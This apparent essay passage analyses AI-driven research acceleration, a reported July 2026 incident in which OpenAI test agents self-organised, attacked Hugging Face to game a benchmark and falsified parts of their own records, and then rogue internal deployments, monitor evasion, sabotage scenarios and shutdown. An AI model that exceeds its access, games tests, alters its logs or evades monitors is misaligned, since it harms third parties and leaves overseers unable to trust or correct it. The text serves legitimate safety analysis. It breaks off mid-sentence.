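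In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so advancing 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrived at roughly 10 times as much. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the staff reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

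The result also provides a rough test of the compute limit. With σ at 0.5 and equal shares, algorithms can advance at most twice as fast, however much labour is added. METR's figure of 1.9, with the same half-and-half split, requires them to advance 2.8 times as fast, or about 2.4 times if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, and both exceed that limit. If METR's estimate is right, AI research probably depends less on experiments than the more pessimistic function implies, at least so far.

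But the estimate of 1.4 from all developers requires algorithms to advance only 1.8 times as fast, which fits under the ceiling. With σ at 0.5, that would take nine times as much labour, so either function is compatible with around ten times as much labour. Anthropic may also have increased its experiment compute faster than before, which METR's finding about training compute does not rule out. Anthropic redacted the evidence about bottlenecks that would help settle the question. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the sceptics, but a limit that appears only with 300 times the labour might not be visible with 10 times.

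The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in response to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human research team in the world and no AI. Before the assessment, the group member with the earliest forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

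Such forecasts depend heavily on measuring productivity well. Using their earlier method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated how many times faster AI made software engineers, subtracted one to get the gain, and projected how often the gain would double. If AI makes engineers three times as fast, the gain is 2, and after two doublings it is 8, which makes them nine times as fast. But if the true speed-up is only 1.5 times, the gain is 0.5 and needs four doublings to reach 8. With a doubling time of six months, that error would make the forecast a year too early, even before accounting for experiments.

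## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents organised themselves

Developers had set up the teams of agents described so far to work together. In July 2026, however, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone organised themselves without permission, and about 700 of them attacked another company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the agents' actions from their messages and records of their reasoning. OpenAI published its own account on the same day.

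### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions warned that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure. But ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

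Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

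There had been warning signs for two months. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents exchanging messages during an ExploitGym run, but the responders on duty advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' messages, and resumed testing. The leaders handling that response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

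### From a request for help to a division of labour

On the evening of 8 July, an agent noticed that other agents were using the same internal service. It had concluded that its task was impossible, so it used the service to post a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. These agents made up at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

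Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could not discover this by trying, because each one's run ended when it submitted an answer. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, and the group spent most of the next few days looking for ways to get past the supposed check.

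About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The newcomer had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder decided that the newcomer should take over its research, and posted a file of notes on what the group had found and what remained to be done. Agents in authorised teams hand over work in much the same way.

The newcomer became the board's main coordinator, though nobody had put it in charge. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, who often passed parts of the work on. To find out how the scoring worked, for example, it assigned the question to one agent. That agent looked for volunteers to run experiments, and several others helped a volunteer prepare. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some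 point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50%.

The group did not depend on this coordinator, however. It sent nearly 20% of all assignments on 9 July but about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active.

### Rules and sacrifices

Hundreds of agents were sharing files and tools, so they needed ways to avoid conflict. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, post HOLD to make others wait, or VETO a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to put files there. It looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

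These rules often failed because nobody could enforce them. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published keys for this by the end of the day, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

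Some experiments needed an agent willing to ruin its own chances. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and ask them to volunteer. A volunteer might disable the program it had been told to attack, knowing that it would almost certainly fail its task if the program did not come back. One agent promised to do this and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, telling it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the others, and appears to have gone ahead. In another experiment, the volunteer never reported back, and within ten minutes the others were warning one another not to try the same thing.

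Many of the volunteers expected to fail anyway, so they gave up less than it might seem. But agents also freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding, in which an agent takes the group's help while working only for itself. Human groups of this size usually need pay, rules or social pressure to get that much cooperation, while only some of these agents needed any pressure.

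### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to find records there of earlier attempts at similar tests, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers reveal private data.

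Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. By that afternoon, about 700 were taking part, and roughly 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

Most of them did not need an order. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

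| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, shared circumstances mattered more than command. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, faced the same kind of impossible task and read the same messages, so it is unsurprising that they reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

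According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

Many agents recognised that this was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was reluctant to run unauthorised code on a real company's systems. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the reluctant agent treated this as permission.

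A few agents refused to take part, and others objected only to particular tactics. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and the way into the company's servers, vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person. That agent evidently had some ethical limits, but they did not rule out the attack.

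No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting the problem was not their task. Others saw no obvious way to contact anyone and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

### How the activity ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. The stoppage weakened the group more than any other event. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. It was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until 20 July.

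Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later and had informed law enforcement, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered OpenAI's admission on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

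Meanwhile, other agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of servers. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. Agents could therefore continue the work without having been in contact with the ones that started it. A security alert that day led staff to begin stopping the test runs.

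The group did not achieve its main aim. By 13 July, it had found no general way past the scorer, and nothing it took from Hugging Face had helped. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained such changes, but the ones the investigators found were small tests. They found no agent that had erased evidence already in its record. OpenAI concluded that the effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

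Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some intermediate goals that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time. They could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The false belief about the scorer is a real example of the shared errors discussed earlier. Hundreds of agents divided up the work efficiently, but much of that work depended on this belief, which one human could have corrected in a sentence.

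### What the investigators could and could not see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. This scope excluded the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators also did not examine how far the agents had penetrated Hugging Face, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

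OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. According to the investigators, the report mentions anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, but they stood by their findings.

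A more serious limitation is that AI did most of the reading. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and analysed them mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

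Some findings are therefore more reliable than others. The figures for the size of the group and the volume of messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators had a saved copy of the board. When they picked 100 messages at random, they could trace 93 to the exact action that had produced them and another six to a particular agent or its software. The findings about the agents' motives depend much more on the AI's interpretation, as does the finding that agents very rarely tried to hide from humans, as opposed to automated checks. This last finding is probably the most reassuring in the report, but also the one a sympathetic AI reader could most easily get wrong.

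### A major warning, or cheating on a bad test?

OpenAI launched all these agents deliberately, but nobody at the company authorised the message board, the coordinators or the attack. The agents worked from OpenAI's research environment and ran commands on other companies' machines. OpenAI restricted access to the research model's weights afterwards, but did not say in its reports whether any agent had reached or copied them. The attack as described did not require this, because an agent can do damage elsewhere while its model keeps running on the developer's chips.

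Cotra, speaking personally, considered the incident a major warning and possibly the last clear one. The publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier mostly involved single agents that altered a test or looked up the answers. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked on shared projects that outlasted individual members. Cotra felt this was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover, which would begin inside an AI company. Cotra also expected that within another six months agents could probably maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside a company, and that future groups might be better at hiding what they had done.

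OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", but its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to break into systems when they had the instructions and supporting software that it uses in its products. OpenAI had also trained the models to work with other agents, so some of them may have mistaken messages on the board for legitimate instructions.

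This explains the agents' behaviour well, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect such incidents to be rare. The notes that agents left in May came from ordinary training tasks, one of which needed a protein database. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have said their own models hacked real systems during testing. Many research tasks also turn out to be impossible, so a company with 100,000 agents would unknowingly assign many such tasks. The agents' modest goal is not very reassuring either, because they were willing to attack a company just to pass a test.

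Cotra's estimate of "more than halfway" is harder to assess, because nobody has a scale for measuring how close a takeover is. The agents showed that they could recruit others, delegate and pass on unfinished work. But they showed little sign of wanting anything beyond a passing score or a more capable group, and they did not try to stay hidden from people for long. Cotra replies that they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. The investigation did not cover what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Testing the research model in such circumstances could show whether Cotra is right, but OpenAI has since blocked access to the model, even for its own researchers.

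## How control could be lost while every copy stays inside

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while their model kept running on OpenAI's machines. People could also lose control of a population of copies without any other company being affected. Agents might run on the developer's machines without permission, approved agents might bias their research, or every agent might obey while people lose track of the work. A company can protect itself against each of these, but most of the protections become harder to use as it comes to rely on its agents.

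### Agents running without permission

The broadest outside study of this danger is METR's Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The companies also explained how they used and monitored their agents. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four.

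According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they rebuilt complex programs without seeing the original code. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a hidden group of agents would probably need most.

METR judged motive mostly by how agents had behaved in practice and gave little weight to staged demonstrations. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of these involved both overreach and deception. But METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power, except in artificial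 scenarios. The podcast host Robert Wiblin overstated the evidence about goals when he summarised the finding as models being able to start minimal rogue deployments at all four companies "in pursuit of their own independent goals". That evidence mostly concerns agents that cheated to complete assigned tasks, though such an agent could still start a rogue deployment if that helped it finish.

Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. The most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning had a good chance of catching misbehaviour. Monitoring systems in use had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. To test Anthropic's system, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could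 plan in private, and monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

On this evidence, METR judged that small rogue deployments were plausible, but that large ones able to survive a determined investigation and shutdown were not. This limit is the best reason not to be alarmed. A small group would be easy to overlook. By the earlier estimates, 100 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 would need only about five H100-equivalents, and Anthropic had more than a million. But 100 agents with ordinary permissions could do little damage to the company. To become dangerous, the group would have to grow or gain wider access, which would give investigators more to find.

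In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a severe rogue deployment inside a company could be worse than exfiltration, because the agents would have far more computing power than they could get outside and could tamper with the company's own work. His example is a group of agents that secretly uses a quarter of the company's computing power. He thinks it is quite unclear whether agents could do this. It would be most plausible once AI systems did most of the research on their own, because staff would then know much less about how the chips were being used.

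The Frontier Risk Report had weaknesses as an independent check. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether others took part and dropped out. Companies could remove non-public details about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. But the companies had no right to block the public report, and METR stood by its conclusions.

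The report's age is a bigger problem. METR did not expect its conclusion to hold for long, and tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026. No second report appears to have come out by 5 December. Since the first report, METR has published narrower work, including an assessment of research speed at Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also examined Anthropic's account of the risk from misaligned models, but they had only Anthropic's own August report to work from.

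Both the agents and the conditions for monitoring them have changed since March. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in tests of new models at the UK's AI Security Institute, many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. METR's conclusion that a company could find and stop a large rogue deployment may still be true, but nobody has published a comparable check since.

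### Approved agents that bias the research

Agents that wanted to influence the company would not need a rogue deployment if they could do it through their assigned work. Stix and colleagues call AI systems "scheming" if they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They warn that a company might unknowingly use scheming systems to automate its research or even replace its safety researchers. The agents could then accumulate access and resources because their jobs required both.

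Training new models is the most sensitive part of this work. An agent that selects training data, writes tests or interprets the results can affect how the next model behaves. If that model helps train its successor, a bias could last long after the company has retired the agents that introduced it.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Dean's computing forecast accompanies, describes a fictional case of this kind. By September 2027, a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Training has given Agent-4 goals that differ from the ones OpenBrain wrote down. Agent-4 does not try to leave the data centre, because OpenBrain is about to trust it to design the next model, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's rules.

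OpenBrain uses an older model, Agent-3, to help monitor Agent-4, but Agent-3 struggles to understand the newer model's work. Researchers then find that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to its processing, as though it had been using part of its ability to spoil the work. The story has two endings. In one, the people in charge find the evidence inconclusive and fear losing their lead over China, so they keep using Agent-4. It builds an Agent-5 that serves its interests, and AI eventually takes over the world. In the other, they restrict Agent-4, investigate further, shut it down and go back to older models.

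The story is useful for seeing what would have to happen, but it is not evidence that it will. For approved agents to take control by shaping their successors, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Training has left the model with a lasting goal that its developer does not want, and the developer's tests have missed it.
2. Enough separate copies act on that goal consistently, though each begins with a fresh context.
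3. The copies know how to give a successor the goals they want, which human researchers cannot yet do reliably.
4. The rest of their work is good enough for the company to keep trusting them.
5. Reviewers miss the bias or mistake it for ordinary error.
6. The company trains the successor on the biased work, and any tests that the copies did not influence fail to reveal the problem.

If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all of them holding would be 1.6%. At 80% each, it would be 26%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and they would change as models became more capable, because a more capable model could probably meet several of the conditions more easily.

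Sabotage also usually takes many actions. Greenblatt contrasts it with a rogue deployment, which a few actions might be enough to start. Suppose agents distort 100 research results. Reviewers recheck a random 5% of all results and recognise a distortion half the time, so each distorted result has a 2.5% chance of discovery. The chance that all 100 escape is

0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8%.

If the agents needed to distort only ten results, the chance would be about 78%. A company therefore has good reason to check its most influential results far more closely than the rest. A commenter on Greenblatt's post points out that the company may have plenty of time to do so. For example, a corrupted batch of training data does no harm until the company trains a model on it.

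But this calculation assumes that the reviewers will try to find the distortions. If they are copies of the model that produced the results, they may share its goal and blind spots, and rechecking every result would then achieve nothing. Reviews by people or by different models are safer. Even an honest reviewer may mistake sabotage for an ordinary error, because agents make so many, such as the faulty programs in alphaXiv's experiment. A company that sees such errors every day may stop asking whether any are deliberate.

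For now, the best protection is that AI still needs people for the most important steps in model training, as METR found at Anthropic. A takeover like Agent-4's is therefore unlikely with 2026 models. Later models are less reassuring because companies are trying to automate those steps. Stix and colleagues recommended that companies test for scheming before using a model internally, limit access according to need, and set up a board and a working team to oversee internal use. These measures would work best if companies adopted them while their staff could still judge the research without the agents' help.

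### When people can no longer follow the work

A company could also lose control without any agent having a hidden goal. Suppose one agent proposes a change to the training software, another reviews it, a third tests it and a fourth summarises the results for a manager, who approves the change. All four do their jobs honestly. After thousands of such changes, the managers may be in charge of a system that none of them could explain or repair.

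According to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's measured research work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. 杨 explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese news report, that work counts as AI-led when people give high-level instructions and supervise while AI does most of the work. None of the work was fully autonomous, so people were still supervising all of it, at least in principle.

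Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made that month. Monitors blocked about 0.002% of them, or one in 47,000. For every billion decisions, that is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 47,000 ≈ 21,000 blocked decisions.

About seven reviewers could examine all of the roughly 690 blocks a day, at five minutes each. But spending ten seconds on each of the billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, the work of about 17,000 full-time employees for a month. In practice, only automated monitors can look at nearly everything the agents do.

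It is tempting to conclude from the low rate that the agents almost always behave well. But the number of blocks depends on the monitors as much as on the agents:

blocks = (harmful decisions × share caught) + (harmless decisions × false-alarm rate)

Two very different companies could therefore report the same figure. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Per billion decisions | Company with good monitors | Company with poor monitors |
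|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of them caught | 90% | 5% |
| Harmful decisions blocked | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless decisions blocked | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| Total blocked | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Harmful decisions missed | 1,000 | 190,000 |

Outsiders can tell from the low rate that the monitors rarely interrupt the agents, so monitoring probably does not slow the work much. A sudden rise or fall would be a good reason to investigate. But outsiders cannot tell from the rate how much the monitors miss, and 杨 notes that it does not measure errors or dangerous behaviour. To find out how much gets through, a company can stage harmful actions and count how many the monitors stop. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, so that they can track figures like this one.

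Even perfect monitors would not solve the problem of the four honest agents. Every decision the agents made was harmless, so the monitors could correctly allow them all while the managers understood less each month.

Anthropic's staff are already trying to keep up by other means. Wilmers and colleagues found that they increasingly do "meta-work", such as building tools that make agents' activity visible. These tools let one person monitor many more agents, but usually by leaving things out. Junior technical jobs have also become a smaller share of the company's hiring, and hiring managers now emphasise judgement and autonomy more than technical expertise. This may make sense while experienced engineers are available. But people usually learn to judge technical work by doing it, so the company could eventually have fewer people who can tell when an agent's summary is wrong.

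A natural objection is that leaders of large organisations can keep control even though none of them follows all the work. The head of a car company cannot explain every part of a car, but can still cancel a model or replace the head of engineering. Managers rely on audits, results and advice from people who know more than they do.

This objection holds as long as someone independent still understands the details. In the car company, engineers can disagree with one another, warn the board or resign, and the company can hire others. If copies of one model do the work, review it and write the reports, the managers may have no independent source of advice. Replacing the model would also mean replacing the whole department at once. A company can reduce this risk by keeping some employees who do the work themselves and by using other developers' models for reviews, but both cost money and slow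 the research.

### Stopping a population the company depends on

In each of these cases, people might need to stop the copies before they fully understood what had gone wrong. Control Room, OpenAI's 35-second halt system, lets staff stop a single job without shutting down everything else, so they are more likely to use it early, when they have only a suspicion.

However, the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene. In July, the agents' message board had been running for about 11 days before staff began stopping the test runs, and a faster switch would have barely shortened that delay. OpenAI has since automated the decision in one case. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached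 the internet. An automatic stop works well for a rule this clear, but is harder to design for biased research or for a system that nobody understands any more.

A company that depends on its agents could become unwilling to halt them, even if the off switch still works. Halting agents that only write experimental code would delay some research, but if they also repair the company's servers, defend its networks and run the monitors, halting them all could leave it open to attack and unable to serve its customers. If staff suspected the model itself, they would have to stop every copy, because all the copies have the same weights. The company would then need an older model that it trusted, or people who could take over. It would also need to know that any work the agents had done on the halt system had been independently reviewed.

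Control Room may not cover all the agents a company depends on, either. OpenAI describes it as a system for research infrastructure. For models that employees use in their daily work, OpenAI emphasises alignment tests and close monitoring.

A pause gives people more time to investigate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company slowed its work in August 2026 because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. During the company's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The full version of such a document, a safety case, sets out evidence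 that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so the company cannot yet produce a rigorous safety case.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop a valuable project, but much weaker evidence that it could manage without its agents. A company can pause the training and testing of its newest models while older copies continue to write its code or run its experiments. Those copies could even help with the investigation. The September pause would have been a better test of OpenAI's dependence on agents if the company had also stopped using them for everyday work, but it has not said that it did.

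A pause also sacrifices more progress as the copies speed up research. If research runs at twice its old pace, an 11-day pause loses as much progress as 22 days of work at the old pace. At 17 times the old pace, it loses about six months' worth. A rival that kept going could gain a much larger lead in the same 11 days. The managers would therefore face the most pressure to keep a pause short when the population was most capable and they had the most to investigate.

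Anthropic has introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more capable. Amodei announced the wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It gives staff time to test a new model before it can influence its successor, which is particularly useful against the kind of bias in the Agent-4 story. Two weeks may be enough to find obvious problems, but a hidden goal that appears only in unusual situations could easily take longer.

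The company could probably keep the wait even if it depended heavily on AI, because it can use its previous model in the meantime. For the same reason, the wait does little to reduce that dependence. If the older copies run the tests and interpret the results, the wait also gives people no independent view of the new model. The waits would add up to 84 days a year if a new model arrived every two months, and 168 if one arrived every month. A company in a close race might then decide that waiting took too much time.

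Agreements between companies could remove some of this pressure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for common rules so that a cautious company would not fall behind. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic wants the option of a verifiable global pause. If every developer stopped at once, none would lose ground to a rival. But each would still have to keep its servers, security and accounts running, and a company that had handed all that work to its copies would need to have practised doing it without them.

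## Whether "proliferation" means leaving human control

People use "proliferation" for at least three things that can happen to AI copies. Their number can grow, the model can spread to new holders or places, or copies can come to exist beyond human control, so that nobody can stop them.

The word alone does not make clear which of these a writer means. When Kinniment and colleagues worried in 2023 about a system that could proliferate, they added "outside of human control", which would have been redundant if the verb already meant that. Kwon and Casper, two researchers at MIT, use the word in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) for something that happens entirely inside a company. Staff can turn one tested system into many variants for different jobs, and each variant then changes in its own way. They write that internal deployment "permits and encourages proliferation without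 natural checkpoints".

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear policy has separate terms for growth and spread. Vertical proliferation means that a country with nuclear weapons builds more of them, or better ones. Horizontal proliferation means that countries or groups that had no nuclear weapons get them. The United States had fewer than ten warheads in 1946 and more than 31,000 in 1967, which was vertical proliferation. Over the same years the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China built their first bombs, which was horizontal proliferation.

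The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is much stricter about the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries than about the growth of existing arsenals. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers may keep theirs, and they promise only to not pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

In these terms, a company that starts more copies or trains a better model proliferates vertically, while stolen or published weights spread horizontally. Vertical growth depends on a scarce physical input, which is enriched uranium or plutonium for warheads and chips for copies. But a software improvement that halves the computing power needed to run a copy can double the population on the same chips, and nothing similar can double an arsenal overnight. Horizontal spread is also easier for AI, because a new holder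 needs only the file and enough chips to run it. It is harder to undo as well, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas South Africa was able to dismantle its nuclear weapons around 1990.

The comparison fails because warheads do not act on their own. In nuclear policy, the holder is always a government or some other group of people, and the number of weapons matters because of what those people might do with them. A large enough population of AI copies might escape its holder's control without passing to any other group of people, and would then in effect control itself.

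Nuclear policy also treats loss of control as a separate problem. If officers fired a missile without orders, people would call it an unauthorised launch, not proliferation, even though it could kill more people than a stolen bomb. A rogue deployment on company servers resembles the unauthorised launch, and stolen weights resemble the stolen bomb. The nuclear precedent therefore supports using "proliferation" for growth and spread, but not for loss of control.

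### Five cases

The table applies the distinctions to five cases. The rogue deployment is hypothetical, and its size is only an example.

| Case | Number of copies | Who authorised them | Can humans observe them? | Can humans stop them? | Have the weights left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents, August 2026 | About 30,000 at once | Anthropic | Yes, mostly through automated monitors | Yes, at a cost to the company's work | No |
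| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | About 1,200 on the message board | OpenAI authorised the tests, but nobody authorised the board or the attack | Yes, but staff missed most of the activity for days | Yes, once staff understood what was happening | OpenAI has not said |
| Small rogue deployment on company servers | Perhaps 100 | Nobody | Only if the monitors and logs are reliable | Yes, once somebody finds it | No |
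| One stolen copy of the weights | None until the thief starts some | The thief | The thief can, but the developer can't | The thief can, but the developer can't | Yes |
| Openly released model | Possibly millions | The developer authorised the release, and users start their own copies | Each user can observe their own | Each user can stop their own, but nobody can stop them all | Yes, on purpose |

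Anthropic's agents and the released model are cases of growth, and the stolen and released weights are cases of spread. None of the five is fully beyond human control. The July agents came closest, because for about 11 days nobody at OpenAI both understood what the agents were doing and acted to stop it. An escaped population that nobody could shut down would fit all three meanings, but none is known to exist.

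Humans may still be able to stop a model's copies after its weights have left the developer. The developer can't stop a thief's copies, but the thief can shut them down. A released model remains under human control in millions of separate places, though no single person or government controls all the copies.

### Should the word mean escape?

The best reason to keep "proliferation" for escape is that a company can recover from most other failures by switching everything off. Suppose people shut down 99.9% of a population of 100,000, so that 100 copies survive. On company servers, those 100 still need the company's chips and electricity, and staff can cut off both. If the 100 were outside and doubled every three days, then after 30 days there would be

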